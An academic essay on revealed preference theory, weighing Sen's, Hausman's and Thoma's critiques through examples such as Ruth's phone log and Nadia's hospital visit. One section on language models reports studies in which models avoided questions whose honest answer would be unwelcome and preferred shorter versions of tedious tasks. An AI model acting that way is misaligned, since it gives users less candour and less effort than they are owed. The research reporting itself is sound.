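Economists usually justify relying on choices rather than statements by pointing out that people give up little by saying they want something. This is a reason to give statements less weight, but not to ignore them. Suppose that nine in ten people who want to spend their evenings reading say so, and that six in ten people who merely like the idea say so too. If an observer initially thinks Ruth is equally likely to belong to either group, hearing her say she wants to read should make him 60 percent confident that she does, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. Her statement would provide no evidence only if both groups made it equally often. An interpretivist can't describe this as estimating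 a hidden fact, but she can count a poor fit with a casual remark less heavily against an interpretation than a poor fit with an expensive purchase.

Words and choices also can't be told apart by how much a person risks. A person who tells her employer that she wants to leave may face serious consequences, whereas Ruth risks less than a minute on each clip she chooses.

Words and choices both need interpreting, so the need for interpretation is not a ground for favouring choices. An observer can't treat "I want to read" as evidence until she knows what Ruth means by it, and that depends on Ruth's beliefs and desires. Similarly, the participants in South Africa read instructions, looked at two pie charts and clicked a button under the lottery they preferred. Each click answered a question, with money at stake. Ross introduces the formal idea of a preference as a generalisation from answers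 to questions of the form "is *x* preferred to *y*?"

Harrison and Ross are more convincing when they point out that people can't report what the models contain. Most investors could not say how steeply their utility curves bend, or notice when they depart from them, so an observer who wants those numbers has good reason to look at choices. But Ruth's remark is about something much simpler. She can tell that she thinks about her novel all day at least as well as an observer could by looking at her phone.

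Economists can often forecast demand from past purchases alone, so they have good reason to leave speech out of a model of demand. But this doesn't justify applying the choice standard to a person, because an economist who ignores Ruth's words has described only the part of her behaviour that matters to a market.

The need for a method that works for every agent doesn't justify ignoring what agents say. Such a method can't require speech, since starfish and pigeons can't talk, but it can use speech where there is some, just as a method for dating buildings can use an inscription without requiring one.

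Interpretivists can therefore discount speech for good reasons in particular cases, but they have no general reason to leave it out. Once they include it, they have to explain more than Ruth's statement that she wants to read. She also buys novels and complains on Monday about how she spent Sunday. Interpretivists who say she simply prefers videos have to treat each of these as an error or a pose, while those who say she prefers reading have to explain the phone log. So interpretivism supports neither the choice standard nor the report standard as a general rule.

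### Coffee, tea and the grain of preference

Ruth's words and her phone log may not concern the same objects. An argument by the philosopher Johanna Thoma in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021) helps show why. She describes drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available each time. Her flatmate can easily explain this. Thoma prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second day she had an important meeting and thought tea would keep her calmer.

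The flatmate has trouble putting the explanation in terms of decision theory. If the options are "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", Thoma seems to prefer each to the other. He can't call her indifferent, because on each day she would have looked for the drink she wanted if he had mislaid it. To restore consistency, he must describe the options in more detail, such as coffee on a day with a meeting and tea on a day without one. Soon he also needs to include whether she is late and whether this is the last tea bag.

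Two drinks and three yes-or-no circumstances already make 16 possible outcomes, and a complete ranking settles all 120 comparisons between them. Thoma doubts that people have an attitude to each outcome. Instead, they have "coarse-grained" attitudes, such as liking the taste of coffee or wanting to stay calm. If they do form a preference about coffee on a day with a meeting and plenty of tea bags, it comes at least partly from weighing these simpler attitudes, so citing that preference adds little to the flatmate's explanation. Thoma concludes that the preferences in decision theory are better understood as patterns in choice, from which an observer may infer the desires that explain them.

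She argues against two forms of mentalism. The first is Dietrich and List's view that a state counts as a preference because it plays a role like that of desire in explaining action. If only coarse-grained attitudes play that role, the preferences in the model don't count as preferences on this view. The second is Hausman's view that a preference is a total evaluation.

Hausman's earlier account suggests a reply. Someone deciding between two drinks has to combine her considerations somehow, and the result is a total evaluation. It can be a real state of mind even though simpler attitudes explain it, just as a verdict is real even though the evidence explains it. Hausman does not assume that ordinary people have ranked everything in advance, and he calls a complete ranking a "remarkable intellectual achievement". Thoma answers that the weighing may lead to a choice with no separate evaluation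 in between. Her answer seems most plausible for habits and snap decisions. It is less plausible for someone who decides on Sunday which job offer to accept and tells the employer on Wednesday, since her mind is made up three days before she makes the choice.

Beck, in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, opposes the wider revival that Thoma's argument belongs to. He argues that none of three strategies for rehabilitating revealed preference theory succeeds. Thoma's premises also do not establish the behaviourist thesis. She may be right that a detailed preference is a poor candidate for an everyday desire, but it could still be a state of some other kind, or a convenient fiction.

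Thoma's distinction survives these objections, and it matters for Ruth. "I want to spend my evenings reading" expresses a coarse-grained attitude. Her phone log records what she did at 9:40 on a Tuesday, when she was tired, the phone was in her hand and the book was upstairs. She could want to read and still prefer one more clip to climbing the stairs, just as Thoma can like coffee better and still drink tea. An interpreter would have to look at many different evenings before concluding that the log contradicts what Ruth said.

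### Language models as a test case

If the intentional stance works for starfish and firms, it should also work for language models. They are an unusual test case because almost all their behavior consists of words.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, August 2026) tested 20 models from ten providers. Earlier researchers had mostly asked models what they would prefer, but this study made them carry out the task they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a task and a version of it twice as long. They usually took the short version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even when both kinds of work required the same amount of text. This gap was larger in more capable models.

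In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all of them most preferred questions that the researchers had built from what models write when free to write anything, which is mostly contemplative prose. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's score by about 310 points on the researchers' rating scale, so a model would pick an otherwise similar question without it roughly six times in seven.

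By Ross's standard, many of these models come fairly close to being agents. The more capable ones come closer, because their choices among questions formed fewer loops like the one in the fruit shopper's purchases. However, several models strongly tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second, which broke Ross's rule that order must not matter. Wang and colleagues estimated this bias separately and removed it from their ratings, much as Harrison and Ross allow for errors. When Wang's team left out the most biased models, the link between capability and consistency weakened somewhat for questions and was no longer statistically significant for a third set of tasks, taken from real occupations.

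Making the models do the work improves on asking them what they prefer, because it gives their choices a consequence. But it is still unclear what the models stand to lose. Money provides a stake in an experiment with people because the experimenter already knows that people want it. A tedious task provides a stake for a model only if the model dislikes tedium, which is what the experiment was meant to find out. In the occupational tasks, the researchers also cut each model off after 300 tokens (short pieces of text), so the models only began the work, although they had no warning of this.

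The results also don't show why the models choose as they do. The contemplative questions came from the models' own free writing, so the experiment may have measured one habit twice, once when the models wrote and again when they chose. An interpretivist can accept that and still call the habit a preference, but a mentalist would want to know whether anything in the model evaluates the options. Wang and colleagues use "preference" only for a disposition to choose, and take no position on whether models experience anything.

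Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested whether models' choices match what they say they value. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then to choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where such values conflict. The match depended heavily on the permitted answers. When a model had to pick a side every time, the value rankings from the two tasks often agreed poorly. When it could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions, and the researchers used only its definite answers to rank the values, agreement rose sharply. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could also decline to take sides in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

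These results make it hard to speak of a single gap between a model's stated and revealed preferences, since changing the answer options can shrink or widen it. They do not show that the models have no preferences. So many answers in the last condition were neutral that the rankings rested on the few that remained, and we can infer little about either ranking from a low correlation between them. "Depends" may also be the right answer. Someone who values both truthfulness and privacy has no reason to rank them before hearing the details, just as Thoma's liking for coffee doesn't settle what she will drink before a meeting.

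The dilemmas in this study were also hypothetical. The models only wrote down which action they would take, so Mahajan and colleagues compared general statements with specific ones. Their results are therefore better evidence about how to question a model than about whether it does what it says.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, come closest to Harrison and Ross's procedure. They gave models decisions in four areas of medical diagnosis, asked what probabilities the models assigned to the unknowns, and fitted the set of costs that best explained the decisions. They accepted the models' stated beliefs but inferred their preferences from their choices. Many models were fairly coherent by this measure, but they were often poor at describing the priorities their decisions implied. A mentalist could call this a failure of self-knowledge,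 whereas an interpretivist has to decide whether to trust the description less or revise the inferred priorities. Anyone who fits the costs to decisions alone has already chosen to trust the decisions over the description.

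## Sen's critique: choice is not enough to show preference

Anyone who infers a preference from a choice assumes something about why the person made it. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in papers from 1973, 1977 and 1993 that choices alone cannot justify such assumptions. He had worked on revealed preference theory himself, studying the mathematics that links patterns of choice to preference rankings.

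### A donkey and two prisoners

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, discusses Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old fable that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Suppose the donkey had saved itself by walking to the left stack. A revealed preference theorist would infer that it considered the left stack at least as good as the right. But the donkey had not judged how the stacks compared. It had good reason to eat from one of them because either was better than starving.

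Being unable to compare the stacks is different from being indifferent between them. An indifferent donkey has compared them and found them equally good, so an extra handful of hay on the left would lead it to choose that stack. A donkey that can't compare them might still be stuck after the handful was added. People are often in this position. Someone with two very different job offers may accept one only because the deadline has arrived, and her choice then suggests a ranking that she never formed. An economist could test for this by improving one offer slightly and seeing whether she switches. But if her answers wavered, he would still have to decide whether she could not compare the jobs or had compared them and chosen carelessly.

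Sen's other example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two partners in separate cells, and each can confess or stay silent. With invented numbers, one prisoner's sentence is:

| | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| He stays silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| He confesses | 0 years | 6 years |

Suppose two prisoners each care only about their own sentence. Confessing saves a prisoner two years if his partner stays silent and four if his partner confesses, so both confess and serve six years. Now suppose they still care only about their own sentences but follow a code they grew up with against betraying a partner. Neither confesses, and each serves two years. An observer who infers their preferences from their choices will conclude that each would rather serve two years than go free at his partner's expense. Neither has that preference, but by acting as if they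 did, both serve less time than if they had confessed.

In experiments, people often choose the cooperative option in such games. Some game theorists attribute this to a lack of strategic sophistication. Sen suggests that the players may be more sophisticated than the theory allows, since a player can ask what preferences he would like the other player to have and then act as if he had those preferences himself.

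### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) distinguishes two motives, sympathy and commitment, that a record of choices does not tell apart. If learning that someone is being tortured makes you feel ill, you feel sympathy, because the other person's suffering lowers your own welfare. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your motive is commitment. On Sen's narrower definition, a person acts from commitment when she chooses an act that she expects to leave her worse off than an available alternative. An act that unexpectedly leaves her worse off doesn't count.

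Suppose a woman named Nadia spends her Saturday visiting a former colleague in hospital when she could have gone to the beach. Here are three invented accounts of her welfare:

| Her motive | Beach | Her own enjoyment of the visit | Happiness she gets from his | Visit in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 10 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Sympathy | 10 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Commitment | 10 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

In the last row, she thinks the beach would be better for her own welfare than the visit, even counting the pleasure she takes in his welfare, but she goes to the hospital because she promised. An observer sees her do the same thing in all three rows, which is walk into a hospital.

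An economist might answer that breaking the promise would make her feel guilty, and that this guilt should be counted. If guilt would lower the value of her day at the beach by 4, the beach is worth only 6 to her and the visit is best for her. But if guilt would lower it by only 1, the beach is still worth 9, and she gives up 2 by going to the hospital. Even in the first case, she may be going because she promised and not to avoid guilt. Sen therefore offers a broader definition, which also covers someone who does what is best for herself but would have done the same even if it weren't. He admits that this is hard to establish, even about oneself, because people don't always know what they would have done.

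Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, explains Sen's disagreement with standard theory through three assumptions that Sen distinguished: that a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption and circumstances, that her only goal is her own welfare, and that she chooses only in pursuit of her own goals. Economists such as Gary Becker dropped the first by letting one person's welfare depend on another's, which allows for sympathy. Sen objects most to the third. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, adds that even when people's goals include the good of others, they can follow rules that go beyond those goals.

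Sen illustrates the distinction between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B takes the large one. When A complains, B asks which he would have taken. "The smaller one," says A, and B replies that A has no grounds for complaint, since that is the one he got. If A would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he loses nothing by B's choice. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment. The economist Geoffrey Brennan doubts that the story shows commitment, and Peacock discusses both this doubt and the possibility that A is following a norm. A might also be cross at B's bad manners. Whatever A's motive, Sen's evidence about it is what A says and feels, because A never chooses an apple.

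Sen wrote that commitment probably shows up in buying most consumer goods only in unusual acts, such as boycotting South African avocados. He expected it to matter more in voting, in paying for public goods such as roads, and in how hard people work when nobody is checking. His critique of the choice standard therefore applies less to studies of shopping, where economists use that standard most.

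### Rankings of rankings

Standard theory gives a person one preference ranking and uses it to represent her interests, her welfare, her view of what she ought to do and her actual choices. Sen calls a person who has no use for distinctions among these four things a rational fool. The economist John Harsanyi had already given people two rankings, an ethical one and a subjective one. As *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains, Sen considered this an advance but pointed out that it gives no basis for choosing when the rankings conflict.

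Sen proposed that people can also rank their rankings. Nadia could rank the acts open to her by her isolated interests, ignoring sympathy, or by her welfare with sympathy included. A third ranking matches what she actually chooses, and a fourth is the one she considers most moral, under which she might be at the hospital every weekend. She can then rank these four, perhaps putting the most moral first, the one she acts on second, her welfare third and her isolated interests last. We learn more about her morality from this than from the top ranking alone, because we also learn how she regards the compromises she makes when she falls short.

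The ordering of orderings need not be moral or complete. Sen's examples include wishing one liked vegetarian food more or enjoyed smoking less. Ruth's remark that she wants to spend her evenings reading may be a wish of this sort. She may prefer the videos when she picks up her phone, yet wish she preferred the novel. Sen points out that people's choices could reveal at most the ordering they act on, so learning the rest requires introspection and conversation.

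### The guest who takes the second-largest slice

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. This goes further than his arguments of 1973 and 1977, which left open the possibility that choices could show whether people choose consistently, even if they don't reveal why people act.

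Consider a dinner guest who likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice on the plate.

| Slices on the plate | He takes |
|---|---|
| small, medium | small |
| small, medium, large | medium |

He breaks a condition that economists call property α, or contraction consistency. Write *C*(*A*) for what someone chooses from a menu *A*. The condition states:

If *A* ⊆ *B*, *x* ∈ *C*(*B*) and *x* ∈ *A*, then *x* ∈ *C*(*A*).

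Property α requires that an option someone chooses from a long menu still be among her choices when the menu gets shorter, as long as the option is still on it. The guest takes the medium slice when there are three, so he should also take it when there are two, but he doesn't. He also violates the weak axiom, because he chose medium over small once and small over medium another time. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, notes that property α is formally the weakest of the classic consistency conditions and seems almost irresistible as a standard of good sense. Yet the guest chooses deliberately, and anyone who shares his idea of manners would find his choices sensible.

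His choice is menu-dependent, meaning that how he compares two slices depends on what else is on the plate. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) distinguishes cases like his from another of Sen's examples, in which a woman accepts an invitation to coffee from a man she has just met, but decides to go home when he adds that they could also smoke marijuana. She breaks the same condition, but only because she learned something about him from the longer menu. The guest learns nothing from the third slice. His rule is about the menu itself, and he couldn't state it without mentioning the other slices.

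Baccelli objects that, in a version of the drugs example where the host offers tea and cocaine, the pattern appears only if the visitor sees the short menu first. If she had already heard the offer of cocaine, she would decline the tea even after the host withdrew the drug. She would then choose to go home from both menus, which violates no consistency condition. This is a good objection to that example, because the visitor learns something between her two choices. It doesn't apply to the example of the guest, who makes the same choices whichever plate he sees first.

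### Describing the options again

Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, replies that such examples work only because the descriptions leave out features crucial to the choice. With those features included, a guest offered two slices chooses between "a small slice, leaving a larger one" and "a medium slice, the largest there". When there are three slices, he can have "a medium slice, leaving a larger one", which was not on the first menu. On this description he never reverses a preference, because he likes bigger slices provided that he leaves an even bigger one.

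Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, account for the guest's choices in another way. They let a norm rule out some options on some menus and ask whether the person picks the best of what remains. The guest can then rank the slices large, medium, small. The norm rules out the medium slice on the first plate and the large slice on the second, and each time he takes the largest slice the norm allows.

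Sen accepts richer descriptions of options. According to Osmani, he himself distinguishes a culmination outcome, such as eating a medium slice, from a comprehensive outcome, which includes how one came to eat it. The difficulty is deciding which features a description may include. If any feature is allowed, including the menu the option came from, we can write (*x*, *A*) for "taking *x* from the menu *A*" and score it 1 if the person takes *x* from *A* and 0 if he doesn't. Every choice he makes then has the highest score available, so even a guest who decides on each plate by tossing a coin maximises this function. No two menus have an option in common, so neither property α nor any other condition that compares choices across menus ever applies. The fruit shopper whose purchases formed a cycle also becomes consistent if "apples on Monday" and "apples on Wednesday" count as different goods.

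Redescription therefore needs a limit, and the natural one is to admit only features that the person cares about, or has reason to care about. "Leaving a larger slice" qualifies, and "offered on a Tuesday" usually doesn't. But the observer has to know something about the guest's aims to draw that line, and this is the outside information that Sen said he would need. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who build a general method of redescription, conclude that it does not weaken Sen's basic argument. Baccelli doubts Sen's claim that every consistency condition has reasonable exceptions, since careful description may remove them, but he thinks that this strengthens the claim that judging consistency requires reference to preference.

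A revealed preference theorist can answer Sen without asking about motives. She can add one feature to her description of the options, whether a larger slice remains, and test how well it predicts the guest's choices. With slices of four sizes, there are 11 possible plates holding two or more slices of different sizes. After seeing the guest choose from two of them, she can predict his choice from each of the other nine, and she could easily be wrong. This is a reasonable way to do science, and it shows that modest redescription has content. But it doesn't show that the guest's choices make sense, since a man who always took the second-largest slice because he thought the largest was cursed would pass the same test. Good predictions therefore don't settle Sen's claim, which is about whether consistency conditions are requirements of reason.

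### Does "preference" need more than one sense?

Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, assesses a more general defence. Neo-Samuelsonians defend an updated form of revealed preference theory. Like the behaviourists, they use "preference" to mean a pattern in choice, and they don't deny that people have motives. In this sense, Nadia prefers the visit in all three rows of her table, and the silent prisoners prefer not to betray each other. On this view, Sen's distinctions may interest a psychologist, but they don't contradict anything the economist has asserted.

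Sen could accept much of this. He wrote that he had no strong views about the correct use of "preference", so long as nobody used it in two senses at once to obtain an empirical conclusion from a pair of definitions. He complained that economists did this. They defined preference as whatever a person chooses, defined utility as a number that represents this preference, and then spoke as if they had discovered that people pursue their own interests. He remarked that, by these definitions, even "a raving altruist" will appear to be maximising his own utility. A neo-Samuelsonian who keeps to her own definition avoids the mistake, but then she can't say that Nadia's Saturday was good for Nadia.

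Hédoin finds that the defence works for consumer choice and markets, but that Sen's criticism remains relevant elsewhere, particularly where preferences are incomplete, as in the donkey's case, or where there are multiple levels of agency. The prisoners may illustrate the second problem. If each asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?", the agent whose aims explain the silence is arguably the pair, so it would be a mistake to attribute the ranking to either man alone.

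Hausman agrees with Sen that preferences are distinct from choices, but objects that economists need only one sense of "prefer", a total comparative evaluation. He denies that they use "prefers" to mean "is better off with". Someone can prefer that a party win a majority in the Senate while rightly believing that the result won't affect her own interests. Moral commitments also have to be part of the ranking, because otherwise a person's preferences and beliefs wouldn't determine what she does, and economists couldn't use them to explain her choices. For Hausman, Nadia prefers the visit even though it is worse for her than the beach would have been.

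Sen and Hausman agree about everything that happens to Nadia, but Hausman's vocabulary makes Sen's point easier to state. A reader who hears that she prefers the visit but would be better off at the beach can't mistake her preference for her welfare. A single ranking doesn't show how her reasons combine, though. She may have weighed the promise against the sunshine and decided the promise mattered more, or she may have treated it as settling the matter without comparing the two. Both lead to the same ranking of beach and visit, but the rankings might differ if the beach became much more attractive, since a promise that she weighs can be outweighed.

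### What the chooser can add

Nadia could tell an observer which row of the table is hers. She might say that she loves the card games with the patient, that seeing him laugh cheers her up, or that she promised. The observer could instead try to infer her motive from further choices. If a friend offered to go in her place and would cheer the patient up just as much, the sympathetic Nadia would go to the beach and have a welfare of 18. The Nadia who enjoys the card games would still go to the hospital, and so might the one who promised. If the patient then released her from the promise, only the one who enjoys the games would keep going. So choices can separate the motives, but only in situations that may never arise, and the observer has to suspect the right motives before he knows which situations to look for. The release from the promise also depends on speech, because the patient has to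 tell Nadia that she is free.

The answer matters to anyone who wants to do something for her. A friend who concluded from her Saturdays that she enjoys hospital visits would arrange more of them. If she goes because she promised, offering her a lift might help her more.

Sen describes how an observer could learn the strength of a person's preferences through conversation, using a method modelled on the way police build up a picture of a suspect by asking a witness which of two faces looks more like him. Suppose Nadia ranks three ways to spend Saturday by her own welfare, with the beach first, a visit second and housework third. The observer shows her two altered rankings, one with the beach and the visit swapped and one with the visit and the housework swapped, and asks which is closer to her own. If she picks the second, her preference for the visit over housework is presumably weaker than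 her preference for the beach over the visit, because reversing a weaker preference changes her ranking less. Sen uses the method to show how much an observer can learn by not relying on choices alone, though he doesn't recommend it as the best one.

People's reports of their motives can also be unreliable, because the norms that shape a choice can shape what people say about it. If the host asks why he took the medium slice, the guest will probably say he isn't very hungry, since admitting he wanted the large one would be almost as rude as taking it. He might tell his wife the truth on the way home. Likewise, Nadia will say she loves coming when she is sitting by the bed.

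Sen mocks the assumption, common among economists, that people answer questions with whatever benefits them most. In his example, a stranger asks a man the way to the railway station. The man points to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open the envelope and look for valuables. Most people don't behave like this, and Sen counts giving a truthful answer without gaining from it as a form of commitment. Commitment, which makes Nadia's choice a poor guide to her welfare, is therefore also a reason to believe her explanation of that choice.

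## Hausman's critique: preference as a total evaluation

Hausman, a philosopher of economics, draws his single sense of "prefer" from economists' own practice, although he thinks that many of them misdescribe it. He looks at what they assume when they use preferences to explain and predict what people do. He finds five assumptions, although textbooks usually list only completeness and transitivity as axioms:

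- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two options.
- **Transitivity.** The agent's ranking contains no loops like the fruit shopper's.
- **Context independence.** Whether the agent prefers *x* to *y* does not vary with the context or with what else is available.
- **Stability.** The agent's preferences stay largely the same over the period that the economist is studying.
- **Choice determination.** An agent who knows which options are available never chooses one when she prefers another, and if she knows of an available option that she prefers to all the rest, she chooses it.

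Nobody meets all five conditions. People can't compare everything, and they sometimes settle for a good enough option when a better one is available. Hausman regards the assumption that people meet the conditions as an exaggeration that does little harm in the right setting. Someone who has narrowed her search for a car to four models may well have a complete and stable ranking of those four. A buyer who can't compare two of the cars still has preferences among the others, so the conditions don't define preference. But Hausman argues that preferences must at least be the kind of thing that could satisfy them.

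### What the definition means

Hausman calls a preference a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because, unlike a desire, it always ranks options against each other.

A preference ranking is total because it has to determine choice. If Jill ranked her options only by how much she would enjoy them, the ranking would not determine her choice, because she might choose a less enjoyable option to help her uncle. A ranking that does determine her choice has to include everything she finds relevant except her beliefs and constraints, such as her budget. A total ranking need not be careful. Jill may have overlooked something important, and part of her ranking may rest on a whim.

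Preferences are subjective because people rank options as they understand them. Hausman uses "evaluation" to mean only a ranking that influences choice. He makes no claim about where the ranking comes from or whether it is rational.

Context independence requires options even more detailed than those in Thoma's example of coffee and tea. For Jack's preference between one scoop of ice cream and two to hold in every context, he would have to compare two complete states of the world that differ only in the number of scoops. Hausman doesn't think anyone does this. He treats it as an idealisation, and gives the same answer to Thoma, adding that a person's observed choices are no more finely described than her attitudes.

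The philosopher Erik Angner objects that Hausman's definition commits economists to the theory that people form preferences by weighing many partial evaluations. Economists have no such theory, and Angner thinks cognitive science has largely refuted the idea. Hausman admits that some of his wording invited this reading. He replies that there could be no theory of how people produce complete and transitive rankings of everything, because people can't produce them. Angner also points out that leading post-war economists explicitly refused to connect preferences with anything subjective. Hausman accepts this as history but thinks those economists, including Samuelson, misdescribed their own practice.

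### Two diners

Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, gives a simple example of why an observer needs to know what people believe. Two men go out for pizza:

| | Prefers | Believes | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony | Pizza Vesuvio | Vesuvio is closed | Pizza Bella Napoli |
| Vincent | Pizza Bella Napoli | both are open | Pizza Bella Napoli |

Suppose Tony is wrong and Vesuvio is open. He and Vincent then choose the same restaurant from the same two options but have opposite preferences. An observer who inferred their preferences from their choices alone would be right about Vincent and wrong about Tony. Hausman concludes that preferences can't be choices. If they were, knowing what someone chose would be enough to know what he preferred.

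A behaviourist could include Tony's belief among the circumstances of his choice. Guala considers this good science but a defeat for behaviourism, which aimed to do without such psychological concepts. The behaviourist also cannot infer Tony's belief from his walk to Bella Napoli without first assuming something about his preference.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) accepts that economists need to take account of beliefs, but only in describing the options. Tony thinks that Vesuvio is closed, so an economist should model him as choosing from a list that doesn't include it. His choice then reveals nothing about how he ranks the two restaurants. The description must fit the agent's beliefs and include any feature she perceives that would change her choice. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism and argues that a preference can still be a pattern in choices between options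 described this way.

Guala's point about the aims of behaviourism has less force against this proposal, because Thoma does not object to mental states in general. She wants to leave motives out of the theory because people choose from habit, impulse, obligation and calculation, and an economist who doesn't specify the motive can use the same model for all of them.

Hausman replies that on this proposal Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice. One chooses Bella Napoli when he could have gone to Vesuvio, and the other chooses it believing he could not. Nobody can see this difference by watching them walk through the door. Beck instead objects that the features that would change someone's choice are the ones her preferences respond to, and that an economist who looks for them is therefore collecting information about motives under another name.

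Beck's objection seems too strong, because an economist can tell Tony that Vesuvio is open and see where he goes. If he turns round, she has learned that the opening hours matter to him, but not whether he likes the crust or the waiter. Hausman's objection is harder to avoid, because the economist also has to know whether Tony believed her. This settles the central point that observers can't infer a preference from a choice without assuming something about what the chooser believed, and Thoma agrees. It remains open whether economists who take account of beliefs should also take account of motives.

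### Outcomes that nobody offers

People have many preferences about things they never get to choose. Suppose Anna and Ben are planning a weekend away. Anna picks the place, and then Ben picks what they do there.

| Place | Activity | Anna's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | Swimming | 1st | 4th |
| Coast | Museum | 4th | 1st |
| Mountains | Hiking | 2nd | 2nd |
| Mountains | Fishing | 3rd | 3rd |

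Anna would most like to swim, but she expects that at the coast Ben would choose the museum. She picks the mountains, and they go hiking. To explain her decision, a game theorist needs her ranking of all four outcomes, although she chooses only between two places. The game theorist also needs to know that Ben prefers the museum to swimming, which Ben never reveals because they don't go to the coast. Hausman argues that if people had preferences only among the things they can choose, game theorists could not define a game like this one.

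Hausman makes a similar point about elections. People vote as they do because of who they want to win, but no single voter chooses the winner. Someone's last vote helps predict her next vote between two new candidates only because it is evidence of what she thinks of their policies and personalities.

A revealed preference theorist can answer that Anna would choose swimming over the museum if the decision were hers. The theorist can then define the game again, but must give up the claim that preferences are patterns in actual choice, because this defence relies on hypothetical choices.

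### Choices that never happen

Thoma defines preference by what an agent chooses or would choose. Hausman first considers actual choices, and imagines that he has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. Two ways of defining preference by actual choices then give unacceptable results. If preferring toast means having chosen it over bran flakes, he doesn't prefer it. If it means never having chosen bran flakes when toast was available, he prefers toast to bran flakes and, by the same test, bran flakes to toast.

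This leaves hypothetical choices. Hausman objects that a hypothetical choice is only a prediction about what someone would choose. To predict that someone would take the toast, we must attribute to him a present disposition to take it if he believed he had the choice. In Hausman's view, a disposition to choose that depends on a belief is a mental preference.

The philosopher Christopher Clarke offers the behaviourist a way to resist this conclusion. He treats "preference" in economics as a technical term, which need not match everyday usage. On his account, "she prefers toast to bran flakes" means that she would choose toast in certain circumstances where bran flakes are available, and those circumstances can include her beliefs. Hausman agrees that economists may redefine the word as they like, as long as the definition matches how they use it.

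Hausman's last step also needs more argument. A disposition that depends on a belief need not be an attitude. Someone may be disposed to sweat when she believes she is in danger, but her tendency to sweat is not an attitude toward the danger. The dependence on belief therefore doesn't prove Hausman's conclusion, though he may still be right, since choosing is more closely connected with the mind than sweating is.

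Guala gives a reason for caution. Suppose Tony was once sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time he felt disgusted, the second time he remembered being sick and decided against it, and the third time he avoided it without thinking. An observer can correctly say that he had the same preference each time without knowing what led to each refusal, just as a cook can know that salt dissolves in water without knowing any chemistry.

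Hausman has therefore shown that preferences are not actual choices. Whether a disposition to choose should count as mental is still open, and the answer depends partly on how broadly one uses the word "mental".

### "Because she preferred it"

Hausman argues that if preferring an option just means choosing it, the answer to "Why did David choose that?" will always be that he preferred it, which repeats that he chose it. The economist Ken Binmore, who defends revealed preference theory, accepts that such a preference can't explain the choice. In a passage quoted in *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*, he insists that we say Pandora prefers one option because she chooses it, and that reversing the explanation is a fallacy.

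Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, rejects the view of explanation on which this objection depends. On a unificationist account, we explain a fact by showing that it belongs to a pattern that covers many other facts. Thoma agrees that revealed preference theory may provide a thin explanation of this kind. She quotes the economist I. M. D. Little, who in 1949 compared the theory to a map of England. A map-maker draws the map only from the terrain, but Little thought the map still explains the terrain.

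This answers the charge of emptiness. If David has chosen the cheapest available option on each of forty occasions, someone who hears that today's choice fits the pattern has learned something. But the pattern doesn't explain why he chooses this way. His friends may want to know whether he is mean or short of money, and the pattern is compatible with both.

Vredenburgh's later paper, *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*, argues that behavioural preferences can also be causes. Its main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated neighbourhoods. Members of two groups, which the paper calls dogs and cats, live on a grid. Each animal stays where it is if at least a certain share of its neighbours belong to its own group. Otherwise, it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this threshold. If the groups are about the same size and have the same threshold,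 they end up randomly mixed when the threshold is below a third and segregated when it is above a third.

The model doesn't specify why any animal moves. Some might dislike the other group, while others might be happy in a mixed area as long as they are not too heavily outnumbered. The pattern depends on the threshold at which animals move, whatever their reasons. If anything we could change to alter an effect counts as a cause of it, then the disposition to move is a cause of segregation.

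Beck uses the same view of causation against behaviourists who identify preferences with choices. To test whether one thing causes another, we have to imagine changing the first and nothing else. Suppose a woman who likes coffee reaches for a cup of it, and someone knocks her hand so that she picks up tea. If her choice of coffee were the preference that explains her other choices, changing that choice should change the others too. She should now prefer a ticket with an even chance of winning tea to one with the same chance of winning coffee. But she would surely still want the coffee ticket, because whatever led her to reach for coffee has not changed.

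This is a good argument against treating one choice as the cause of another. It has less force against Schelling's model, where the imagined change is to the disposition itself, for example by rewarding the dogs for living among cats. Beck would then ask how a disposition that lies behind many choices differs from a mental state in the functionalist sense, and it is hard to find much difference in humans.

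This dispute is largely settled for individual choices. *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* grants that a person's reasons often explain a single choice better, partly because they also apply to options that are new to her.

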